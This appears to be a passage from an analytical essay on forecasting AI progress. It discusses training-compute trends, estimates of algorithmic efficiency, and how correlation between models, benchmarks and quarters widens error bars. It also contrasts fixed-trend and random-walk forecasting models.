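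An analyst who starts in 2016 instead of 2010 gets a midpoint about 90 times as high and a standard deviation half as large. The true averages are somewhat higher than the midpoints because more models appeared late in each window. Only the start date differs between the two calculations, so an error bar around "average log compute" would mostly reflect the choice of dates. The doubling time changes much less, from 5.6 to 6.7 months, as long as the window begins after 2010. A window that straddles 2010 mixes two growth rates, so the slope also depends on the dates.

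### GPT-5 and the missing models of 2026

Since about 2024, the models trained with the most compute have not always been the best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier whole-numbered generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before.

The explanation is a shift from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, to post-training, in which it learns from selected tasks and feedback. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to train "reasoning" models that gained far more from extra post-training. Epoch roughly estimates that a developer could now reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example,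 spending $2 million on post-training and $20 million on pre-training achieves what used to take $2 million and $200 million. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch suspects that the company lacked the time, the data and the compute for experiments.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, which is growth by a factor of at most 1.6 a year. The compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 5 a year, or more than fiftyfold over two and a half years. The growth rate of "frontier training compute" therefore depends heavily on whether "frontier" means the largest models or the best ones.

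Training compute has become harder to define. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, though it thinks that developing GPT-5, experiments included, probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. Developers may also use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI considers it unclear whether the large model's compute should then count towards the smaller one. Measured growth in training compute can therefore slow down or speed up when developers divide compute differently among final training runs, experiments and data generation, even if the total resources behind a model stay the same.

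Epoch expected the departure from the trend to be short. By one estimate, developers were scaling up the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would use as much compute as the rest of training within little more than a year, and scaling it further would then require larger training runs overall. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

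Outsiders can't readily check that prediction, because there seem to be no public compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On the 5-times-a-year trend, the largest run in November 2026 would be around 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. *Trends in AI* puts total growth since 2020 at about 10,000-fold. That would take 5.7 years at the same rate, so the data behind the current figure probably end in 2025 or early 2026. Forecasters most need data from the period after that, and without it a slowdown after Grok 4 could go unnoticed for some time.

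### Inferring efficiency from equal performance

The simplest way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to pick an old model, find newer ones that perform equally well, and see how much less compute they took to train. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. They found that by 2019, training a model to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute, which means the compute needed had halved about every 15 months.

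The answer depends on the chosen level of performance. When Ho and colleagues tried the method on language models in 2024, the required compute halved every 5.9 months for the level of GPT-2, every 6.9 months for Gopher and every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM. They preferred a statistical model that uses all the data at once, an approach that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had introduced for image recognition in 2022, with a halving time of 9 months. The version for language models is

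L = (A/N^α)·e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β)·e^(−b(Y − Y₀)).

L is the model's error in predicting a test text, N and D are parameters and tokens as before, and Y is the publication date. Without the exponential terms, this is an ordinary scaling law, in which the error falls as the model and its data grow. With them, the same N and D give a lower error each year. Parameter efficiency grows at the rate a/α and data efficiency at b/β. Compute is proportional to N times D, so compute efficiency grows at the sum of the two rates.

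The published coefficients give a sum of 0.004/0.068 + 0.036/0.040 = 0.96 a year, which implies a halving time of ln 2/0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The median over bootstrap samples is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This estimate uses one of around 90 specifications and data from about 231 language models published up to 2023. Pooling the ten specifications that best predicted held-out models gives 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

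Stating halving times in months makes the uncertainty about total gains look smaller than it is. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their halving times to a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023, a number that other writers often repeat. They warn that they never directly observed a gain that large. Over the same nine years, the two ends of their main interval for the halving time imply gains of about 190 times and 17 million times.

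Anson Ho also led the 2025 Rosetta Stone paper, which measures efficiency on the combined capability scale. It assumes that a model's capability is k·log(compute) + b, where k is how much capability rises with log(compute) and b is the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in one generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a fixed capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

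But k varied from 0.12 to 0.20 between the three generations, and an error in k affects the estimate twice. If k is too low, too little of the past gains is attributed to compute, which raises the growth of b, and the formula then divides that growth by the same low k. The Llama 3.1 models alone imply algorithmic progress of 20 times a year, and the Llama 2 models alone imply 4 times. Including the statistical error, the range is 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no algorithmic progress.

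Converted to yearly factors, the estimates have risen from 1.7 (Hernandez and Brown) to 2.5, 2.7 and now 6. The later studies also changed the domain, the measure of performance and the method, so this rise doesn't show that progress has accelerated. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, gives a much higher estimate of 16 to 60 times a year for catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that an earlier model already had. Latecomers know which methods worked and can train on a stronger model's output, so catch-up may well be faster than progress at the frontier, and forecasters shouldn't use its rate for the frontier.

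### Gains that depend on scale

All these rates assume that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without particular innovations. Most innovations since 2017 each saved less than half the compute, and their savings overlapped. All the changes together, including the move from older networks called LSTMs to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times.

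The transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 compute budgets gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to early transformers. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data adds a factor of 3.7. Smaller innovations bring the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 to 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Changes whose benefit depends on scale account for 88% of that total, measured logarithmically.

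The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long, and the total is sensitive to small errors in the slopes. The total also leaves out post-training and most improvements in data, both of which Gundlach and colleagues mention as possible sources of further gains. Still, controlled experiments give better evidence about causes than a regression on published results.

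If this is right, algorithmic efficiency rose partly because training compute rose, and developers would have gained much less from the same ideas at a constant scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total efficiency gain over the decade may have been only about 20 times, less than the 32 times that Moore's law implies for hardware. A slowdown in compute growth would then reduce forecast progress both directly and by slowing efficiency gains.

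The measured rate of efficiency improvement also depends on the baseline. In one calculation, the efficiency of a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, a newer type of transformer, grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary transformers, the same models are always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero.

### The correlation of 0.45

The 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues includes a rare attempt to measure dependence between results. Some papers contribute many models to the data, 14 in one case, and models from the same paper share code, data and training methods. In the main analysis, Ho and colleagues kept at most three models per paper. As a check, they kept every model and estimated a correlation of about 0.45 between the errors for models from the same paper.

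The rho of 0.45 is the correlation between results from the same paper, not between one quarter and the next. The check treats any two models in a paper as equally correlated. It assumes, without testing, that models from different papers are independent, even if they appeared in the same week and used the same new technique. An analyst therefore can't put 0.45 into the effective sample size formula for a time series.

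The check produced a median halving time of 8.1 months with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 13.8, against 8.4 months and 4.5 to 14.3 in the main analysis. Ho and colleagues call the two consistent, and in months the new interval is only about 11% wider. In halvings per year, the unit a forecast uses, the interval widens by nearly 80%, from 0.8–2.7 to 0.9–4.1. At the new lower end of 2.9 months, efficiency grows almost 18-fold a year, compared with 6-fold at 4.5 months. But that lower end comes from only 100 bootstrap samples, so two or three extreme draws determine it.

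### Two inputs that rise together

Ho and colleagues note in the same paper that developers introduced better algorithms and larger budgets at the same time, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart. Suppose capability rises by 1 unit a year while compute grows fivefold, or by 2.32 doublings. If each doubling of compute adds 0.3 units, compute explains 0.7 units of the yearly gain and algorithms explain the other 0.3. Algorithms then add as much as one more doubling of compute would, so efficiency doubles each year. If a doubling of compute adds 0.2 units, efficiency grows by a factor of 6.4 a year, and if it adds 0.1, by a factor of about 200.

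All three accounts fit a steady trend equally well, and they give the same forecast as long as compute keeps growing at the same pace. If compute stopped growing, progress would continue at 30%, 54% or 77% of its former speed, depending on the account (assuming that efficiency doesn't itself depend on scale).

Only models that depart from the shared trend, such as one that used unusually little compute for its date, can help separate the effects of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. The variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − r²), is the factor by which a correlation of r between the inputs increases the variance of the estimated effects. At r = 0.95 it is about 10, so the standard errors are about 3.2 times as large as they would be with unrelated inputs. A sample of 231 models then provides about as much information on the separate effects as 23 models with unrelated inputs would.

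In studies that use date as a proxy for algorithmic progress, r is the correlation between log compute and date. Sevilla and colleagues found that date explained 70% of the variation in log compute from 2010 to 2022, which makes r about 0.84 and the variance inflation factor 3.3. If the sample includes only record-setting models, an r of 0.95 is plausible, because the small and unusual models that deviate from the trend are excluded. Forecasters care most about these frontier models, but restricting the sample to them makes it harder to separate the effects of compute and algorithmic progress.

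The fitted coefficients of the 2024 study show a similar trade-off within efficiency itself. The intervals for a, the yearly gain in the use of parameters, and b, the yearly gain in the use of data, both include zero. When one is high in a bootstrap sample, the other tends to be low, and only their combined effect is reasonably certain. A simpler version, with compute in place of separate parameters and data, was less accurate still, estimating almost no effect for compute and compensating with a halving time of 1 to 5 months. Ho and colleagues rejected it because it predicted held-out models badly and ignores that a model needs both size and data.

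More data would reduce the inflated standard errors but wouldn't remove bias. Developers with unusually large budgets may also have better researchers and better data, in which case even deviations from the trend would reflect both inputs. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this kind of bias could lower the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. Experiments avoid the problem by changing one input at a time, and comparisons within a Llama generation come close to doing the same. However, the experiments use small models, and the Llama comparisons cover only three generations of four models each.

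### What detrending can remove

If log compute grows at a constant rate, subtracting a fitted line corrects for the choice of time window. The deviations have a mean of zero whatever the start date, and the trend no longer adds to the variance. A constant rate is a fair approximation within a single era of compute growth, although it leaves open whether the deviations fade or persist.

Subtracting a straight-line trend does not remove a change in the growth rate. One version of the worked series grows by 0.5 doublings a quarter for ten quarters and then by 1.0 for ten more, with no random scatter. A single straight line through the 21 levels leaves five points above it, then eleven below, then five above. These deviations have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.83, even though the series contains no shocks. An analyst who mistook this for real dependence would widen the error bar and keep a growth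 rate of 0.75, when the current rate is 1.0. Fitting two lines would fix this case, but the analyst would then have to find the break and estimate the current rate from half the data.

Detrending doesn't help separate the effects of compute and algorithms. Regressing capability on log compute and date gives the same compute effect as subtracting a linear time trend from both capability and log compute, then regressing one remainder on the other. The original regression therefore already detrends the data, and its standard errors are inflated because it estimates the compute effect only from the remainders. The trend shared by compute and algorithms accounts for most of the growth in both, but it provides no information about how much each contributed to capability.

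## Why results from neighbouring models move together

Deviations from the trend in a progress series probably aren't independent, although the classical error bar is calculated as if they were. Developers adopt each other's methods, build new models partly from old ones, and test them on much the same benchmarks. Researchers have documented some of this dependence, mostly as correlation between models or between benchmarks. There is far less evidence about correlation between successive quarters, the kind that widens the error bar of a growth rate.

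### Methods that spread between laboratories

The clearest recent case is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI released the first such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind took the ECI record with its own reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, about six and a half months later. OpenAI's o3 took the record back 16 days later.

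Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares several growth curves on four measures of capability. On three of them, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A shared jump is expected if results cluster, since models from several developers rise above the old trend in the same period. But Epoch cautions that the split doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because within a few months developers also began to use more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and more compute for each answer. The data therefore can't show that any one method caused the jump.

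The small gaps between leading developers are also consistent with fast copying. In the 2025 estimates by Ho and colleagues, the ten best models, which included some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 capability units of each other. At the frontier's growth rate of 0.55 units a year, that is a little over four months of progress. But developers who buy similar chips and train on similar data might stay that close without copying anyone.

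Even when a method spreads, its effect on quarterly increments depends on how fast the gains arrive. Suppose a new method produces one extra doubling of the time horizon. If the whole gain arrives in one quarter, that quarter's increment is large and the next is normal, so there is no autocorrelation. If developers need four quarters to exploit the method fully, four neighbouring increments are each 0.25 doublings above normal, which is positive autocorrelation. If growth stays faster permanently, the series has a structural break. Reasoning training looks more like one of the slower cases, but a single episode is not enough to estimate rho.

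### Models from the same developer

A developer's next model may reuse the data, code and sometimes the trained parameters of the last one, and mostly the same people build it. In the most extreme cases of overlap, two entries in a dataset are the same model. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a leaderboard with 548 entries, but each entry was a base model at one reasoning setting, so a single model could appear several times.

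Some evidence suggests that strengths persist from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the variation between models. The first component was general capability and captured about half the variance. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, which require many steps and often tools, but weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, from two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the bottom five were all OpenAI models.

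Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the prediction errors of their capability scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. METR's time horizons come from software tasks, so if Claude models share a strength in coding, several Claude records in a row could all lie above the general trend. This seems plausible, but profiles of strengths and weaknesses don't show how strongly successive increments are correlated.

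### A series that keeps only records

The frontier series includes only models that beat the previous record, which creates a further dependence between its results. The series can't fall, and each entry raises the score that later models must beat to be included.

A frontier series, which includes only record scores, rises even when nothing improves. If 20 models have scores drawn at random from one unchanging distribution, the expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6. With a normal distribution, the last record is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Real AI progress is far larger than this, but measurement errors still affect which models enter the series, because a model is more likely to set a record if its score was too high by luck.

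Record-keeping could make neighbouring increments move together or apart. If a lucky measurement puts one record half a doubling too high, the increment leading up to it is half a doubling too large and the later ones are too small by the same total, which produces negative autocorrelation. But if scores are exact and each new model builds on the last one, including its failures, increments are positively correlated. After a record, the next model starts from the frontier and needs only a small gain to set another, whereas after a setback it must first recover lost ground. Both mechanisms probably operate in real data, and the balance may differ between measures.

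Epoch AI checked whether keeping only record-setting models had affected the conclusions of its 2026 comparison. It repeated the comparison with all the main numbered releases of three developers, whether or not they set records. It also made two daily versions of the frontier, one holding each record constant until the next and one drawing a line between consecutive records. The main conclusions held in all versions. The daily versions turn a few dozen records into hundreds of values without adding information, so Epoch's stability check left out a tenth of the period at a time instead of single days.

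A rolling statistic can have the same problem. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) added models one by one in order of release and recalculated how much of the variation in benchmark scores the first principal component explained. Krakauer then compared the resulting sequence with 10,000 random reorderings of it and found a break in early 2024 (p = 0.004). Yet each value in the sequence shares all but one of its models with the value before, as Krakauer acknowledges. The sequence changes slowly by construction, and reordering removes that smoothness, so even random drift can look like a significant break.

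### The variance of an average

We can calculate how correlation between increments affects the error of their average, whatever causes the correlation. Suppose each increment has variance σ² and the correlation between two increments decays geometrically, to ρᵏ when they are k quarters apart (first-order autocorrelation).

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Among n increments, there are n variances of σ². There are n − k pairs at a distance of k quarters, and each pair contributes its covariance, σ²ρᵏ, twice. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average:

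(σ²/n) · [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n)ρᵏ], with k running from 1 to n − 1.

Under independence, ρ is zero and only the classical σ²/n remains. In a long series, k/n is close to zero at every distance where the correlation still matters, and the sum approaches ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …, which equals ρ/(1 − ρ). The bracket then approaches

1 + 2ρ/(1 − ρ) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

Multiplying σ² by this factor gives the long-run variance, which takes the place of σ² in the classical formula. Dividing n by the factor gives the effective sample size. For 20 observations, the results are:

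| Rho | Factor for the variance | Factor for the standard error | Effective sample size | Effective sample size without the long-series approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 1.36 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| 0.45 | 2.64 | 1.62 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 1.73 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| 0.7 | 5.67 | 2.38 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The approximation slightly overstates the loss, especially at high rho, because a short series has few pairs of distant observations. Negative autocorrelation makes the classical standard error too large, by about a third at a rho of −0.3.

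No one seems to have published a reliable rho for quarterly AI progress. The value of 0.45 used here is only an illustration, borrowed from the correlation between models in the same paper. It raises the standard error of growth in the worked series by a factor of 1.62, from 0.112 to 0.182 doublings a quarter. The 95% range for the growth rate becomes 0.39 to 1.11, so the doubling time could be anywhere from 2.7 to 7.6 months, compared with 3.1 to 5.7 under independence. The horizon might therefore grow by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 21 in a year.

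The standard error of the Sharpe ratio also rises, but by a factor of less than 1.62. Under independence, its variance has two parts, 1/20 = 0.050 from the error in the mean and 1.125/20 = 0.056 from the error in the scatter. The first part grows by the full factor of 2.64, to 0.132. The second depends on squared deviations. If the increments are normally distributed, neighbouring squared deviations have a correlation of only ρ², so this part grows by a factor of (1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²) = 1.51, to 0.085. The standard error is the square root of the total, which rises from 0.33 to 0.47, and the 95% range for the ratio of 1.5 widens from 0.86–2.14 to 0.59–2.41.

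An analyst with real data would have to estimate ρ from the same 20 increments, with a standard error of about 0.2. An estimate of 0.45 would be compatible with true values from 0.06, which barely changes the error bar, to 0.84, which makes it 3.4 times as wide. Estimates from such short series also tend to be too low, by about 0.12 in this case. The correlation may not fade geometrically either. If a new method lifts growth for exactly four quarters and then stops, ρᵏ is the wrong pattern at most distances. The first formula still works if the true correlation at each distance replaces ρᵏ, but 20 increments are too few to estimate 19 separate correlations.

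### Ten benchmarks and one jump

Scores on different benchmarks also move together, which limits how much independent information can be gained by adding benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks it tracks. Benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as benchmarks from the same field (0.79).

Results from neighbouring models move together partly because scores rise over time. A model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test, and Epoch warns that benchmarks with a wide range of release dates show higher correlations for this reason. Krakauer removed the trend by regressing the scores of 19 models on their release dates, separately for each of five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. The remaining deviations still had an average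 correlation of 0.71, so a model that scored above the trend for its release date on one benchmark usually did so on the others.

Zhu's larger sample gives a similar but less certain result. Across 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.79. Zhu used factor analysis, which is related to principal component analysis but considers only the variation that benchmarks share. The leading factor accounted for 74.5% of this shared variation, and for 59.6% after an adjustment for release date. The 95% interval for the change runs from a decrease of 33 percentage points to an increase of 5, so the trend may explain much of the common factor or none of it. Zhu also cites Ryan Kearns's study of an older leaderboard, in which removing the effect of model size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

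*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variance in 156 language models' scores on ten benchmarks. This analysis and Zhu's both took their scores from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. They probably share many models and test results, which would make the paper's support for Zhu's result less independent.

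If K benchmarks each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is σ²[1 + (K − 1)r]/K. They are therefore equivalent to K/[1 + (K − 1)r] independent benchmarks, a number that never exceeds 1/r. With Krakauer's correlation of 0.71, five benchmarks are equivalent to 1.3 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.4. Even with Kearns's 0.48, the limit is 2.1.

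More benchmarks do help to show that a particular model is better than its predecessor. Each test has flaws and random errors of its own, and a jump on ten of them is unlikely to be a fluke on all ten. But the growth rate depends on how often such jumps happen and how large they are, and for that purpose ten benchmarks lifted by the same training method record one event. An analyst who pools the quarterly increments of ten benchmarks over five years has 200 numbers. With a correlation of 0.71 between benchmarks, they carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and with a rho of 0.45 between quarters as well, about 10. (The 0.71 comes from differences between models, so it is only a rough guide to the correlation between quarterly increments.)

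Benchmark scores can share a common factor even if no single advance improves all of them. In *Benchmark Scores*, Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which a single underlying ability drives most scores, with a "contingent" one, in which the abilities are separate and developers pay to improve all of them at once. Scores look much the same in both cases, though Epoch takes the distinct profile of the Claude models as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Even under that explanation, the benchmarks aren't independent evidence about future growth, because progress on all of them would slow if investment did.

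The correlation between benchmarks may also have weakened. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, Krakauer's first component explained 92% of the variance in scores on four benchmarks. Among four models released from September 2024 on, it explained 64%. Reasoning training might well have improved mathematics more than factual recall, which would make the benchmarks less redundant than before. But as Krakauer says, four models are too few to show that the correlation has weakened.

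### One speedup or two in 2024

Progress on the ECI and growth in METR's time horizons both sped up in 2024, and Epoch AI describes the two accelerations as consistent with each other. The two scales track each other closely. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from their capability score to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and it predicted the horizons with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). The scales could agree this closely because both are sound or because both have the same flaw.

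Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that a capability scale could show a speedup even if progress across a fixed range of skills had been steady. From 2024 on, researchers released many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. A scale built from these tests favours what the new models do best. Lewis cites the slopes in the ECI model, which describe how sharply a benchmark separates models of similar capability. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. METR's suite has a similar break between very short software actions and longer tasks. Models began to succeed on the longer tasks at about the time the trend steepened, and if those tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would appear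 to accelerate there.

Steeper slopes alone wouldn't produce a speedup in the ECI, because the model corrects for them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on the first and 13 on the second. A large rise on a steep benchmark therefore counts as a modest gain in capability, if the slopes are right. Lewis accepts that his evidence also fits the possibility that slopes are steeper and the model corrects for them properly, and he calls the analysis "far from conclusive". He adds that older benchmarks may have flat slopes only because most of the tested models are recent and score near the maximum on them. The objection therefore depends on the claim that the new benchmarks measure a different mix of skills, which the slopes can't establish.

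The other measures in Epoch AI's comparison don't settle the question. An index of mathematics benchmarks also accelerated, but most of its tests date from 2024 or later, so it could have the same bias. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Lewis would expect this from a single benchmark that stays the same. Epoch suggests instead that developers haven't trained their models for WeirdML's conditions, which allow five attempts and no outside tools. It also notes that only about a year of WeirdML data precedes the reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably.

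Epoch moved the ECI to a new statistical method in November 2026, three months after Lewis's essay. The new version still gives every benchmark the same S-shaped curve, shifted and stretched, so the objection still applies. Recomputing the index from benchmarks that existed before the first reasoning models would be a more direct test. Lewis decided against this because so little data would remain that even a real acceleration could fail to show up, but if a speedup did show up, it would be strong evidence against his explanation. Reasoning training was a large and deliberate change, so some of the acceleration is probably real. Until someone separates that part from the effect of the new tests, the ECI and METR's horizons together are little more than one piece of evidence for the acceleration.

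## Whether progress follows a fixed trend or a random walk

The correlations discussed so far widen an error bar by a factor of about two or three. The choice between a fixed trend and a random walk with drift can matter far more. Three years ahead, the 95% range for the worked series is a factor of about 2.4 either way under a fixed trend and about 20 under a random walk. Both models fit most short series well, and statistical tests rarely determine which is right.

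### Two models behind one straight line

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write down both models for the falling costs of technologies. Let yₜ be the logarithm of the measure at time t and μ the average growth per period. The fixed trend is

yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ,

where the deviations eₜ are independent of each other. The random walk with drift is yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ. Adding up its steps gives

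yₜ = y₀ + μt + (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₜ).

The fixed-trend and random-walk models both contain the term μt, which is a straight line on a log plot. The only difference is that the fixed-trend model adds a single temporary deviation to this line, while the random walk adds the sum of all past shocks.

A close fit to a straight line is hardly any evidence for a fixed trend. In the worked series, the line rises by 15 doublings over 20 quarters. The accumulated shocks of a random walk would have a standard deviation of 0.5 × √20 = 2.2 doublings by the end, and the slope of a fitted line would adjust to match much of that. A line through the 21 levels explains about 98% of the variation if the series is a random walk, and about 99% if it is a fixed trend with deviations of 0.5.

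AI progress probably involves both permanent and temporary shocks. Developers don't forget a training method once they have found it, so a breakthrough should raise the level for good. A delayed release lowers the level for one quarter but doesn't affect the next. Errors in measuring a single model also disappear when the next model takes the record.

### The worked series three years ahead

To forecast a random walk, an analyst starts from the latest level and adds the average increment once for each coming quarter. As in the earlier one-year forecast, the error comes from future shocks and from the estimated growth rate. With m past increments and a forecast τ quarters ahead, the shocks contribute a variance of τσ² and the growth rate contributes τ²σ²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the total is

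σ²(τ + τ²/m).

With σ = 0.5, m = 20 and τ = 12, the forecast variance is 0.25 × (12 + 7.2) = 4.8, so the standard error is 2.19 doublings. The central forecast is 9 doublings, or growth by a factor of 512. The 95% range extends 4.3 doublings either way, a factor of about 20, so it runs from 26 to about 10,000. Farmer and Lafond also allow for the error in estimating σ by using Student's t distribution, which raises the factor of 20 to 24.

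If progress follows a fixed trend, the analyst forecasts by extending the fitted line. If the levels scatter around that line with a standard deviation of s, the variance of the forecast error is s²(1 + 1/n + d²/S), where n is the number of levels (21), d is the distance from the middle of the data to the forecast date (22 quarters), and S is the sum of the dates' squared distances from the middle (770). With s = 0.5, the variance is 0.42, and the 95% range is a factor of 2.4 either way, from 210 to 1,230.

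Setting both σ and s to 0.5 is an illustrative assumption, because σ is the standard deviation of the increments and s is that of the levels around the trend line. If the levels deviate independently from the line with an s of 0.5, the increments have a standard deviation of 0.71. Keeping that standard deviation at 0.5, as in the worked series, requires an s of 0.35, which narrows the range to a factor of 1.9.

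The equal values are, however, close to what an analyst could see in practice. A line fitted to a random walk with σ = 0.5 typically leaves residuals of about 0.6, and the formula for a fixed trend then gives a 95% range of about a factor of 3. But the extrapolated line's actual errors have a standard deviation of about 2.5 doublings, so that range would contain the outcome less than half the time.

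Farmer and Lafond generalise the random walk to include intermediate cases by making each increment μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁, where the v are independent shocks and θ is the share of a shock that carries over into the next period. When θ is −1, the next period cancels the shock completely, which gives the fixed trend again. The table applies their formula to the worked series, with increments of standard deviation 0.5 in every row.

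| Model | θ | Autocorrelation of increments at one step | 95% range after three years, factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trend with independent deviations | −1 | −0.5 | 2.6 |
| Random walk, with half the variance of increments from measurement error | −0.27 | −0.25 | 9 |
| Random walk | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Random walk with shocks that carry over | 0.63 | 0.45 | 55 |

The figure for the fixed trend is 2.6 here instead of 1.9 because this forecast uses only the first and last levels, not a line through all of them. The θ of 0.63 best matched the errors of past cost forecasts for 53 other technologies, but nobody knows whether it suits AI.

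### When the iid formula overstates the error

Dependence between increments doesn't always make the classical error bar too narrow. Under a fixed trend with independent deviations eₜ of variance s², each increment is μ + eₜ − eₜ₋₁. A high deviation raises one increment and lowers the next by the same amount. The variance of an increment is 2s² and the covariance between neighbours is −s², so the autocorrelation is −0.5 at one step and zero at every longer distance.

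The bracketed factor in the earlier formula for the variance of an average of correlated increments becomes 1 + 2 × (19/20) × (−0.5) = 0.05. The true variance of mean growth is a twentieth of what the iid formula gives, so the iid formula overstates the standard error by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. For the worked series, the standard error falls from 0.112 to 0.025 doublings a quarter, and the 95% range for the doubling time narrows from 3.1–5.7 months to 3.8–4.3 months.

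Mean growth depends only on the first and last levels, which explains the size of this effect. Under a fixed trend, each of those levels includes only one deviation from the trend, however long the series is, whereas under a random walk the last level includes all 20 shocks.

The shortcut n(1 − rho)/(1 + rho) would have missed most of this. It corrects the standard error by a factor of only √3 because it assumes that the correlation fades geometrically, when here it stops after one step. An estimate of rho near zero can also mislead, because the effects of measurement error and gradual adoption of methods may cancel at a lag of one step. Measurement error has no effect at longer lags, but the effect of gradual adoption may continue for several quarters. An analyst who looked only at neighbouring increments would see no dependence and keep an error bar that is too narrow.

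### Regressions that find what isn't there

Random walks cause a different problem when analysts relate one series to another. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated 100 pairs of unrelated 50-step random walks and regressed one walk in each pair on the other. With a t-test at the 5% level, the result should have been significant in about 5 cases, but it was significant in roughly three-quarters of them. The t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, had an average size of 4.5, where 0.8 would be normal. The standard errors were too small by a factor of 5.6, so a valid test would have required a t-statistic of 11.2 instead of about 2. With five unrelated random walks as explanatory variables, 96% of the regressions looked significant.

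A random walk that has drifted upward tends to stay high for a long time, so 50 values contain only a few separate movements, which can easily match those of an unrelated series by chance. When Granger and Newbold used increments (the changes from one value to the next) instead of levels, the rate of false findings fell to between 2% and 10%. They recommend increments for strongly autocorrelated series, but not as a universal cure, because a test still went wrong about twice as often as it should when the increments were themselves autocorrelated. They also cite a regression of British consumption on spending and the money stock from 1947 to 1962, in which R² (the share of variation explained, adjusted for the number of variables) was 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in increments.

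A shared upward drift makes the problem worse. Two series with the same drift and scatter as the worked series, but unrelated shocks, would have an R² of about 0.97. The R² of 0.85 that Ho and colleagues found between their capability scale and METR's time horizons is therefore weak evidence that the two measures are related beyond their shared trend. They probably are, since both cover many of the same models, but comparing their increments would be a better test.

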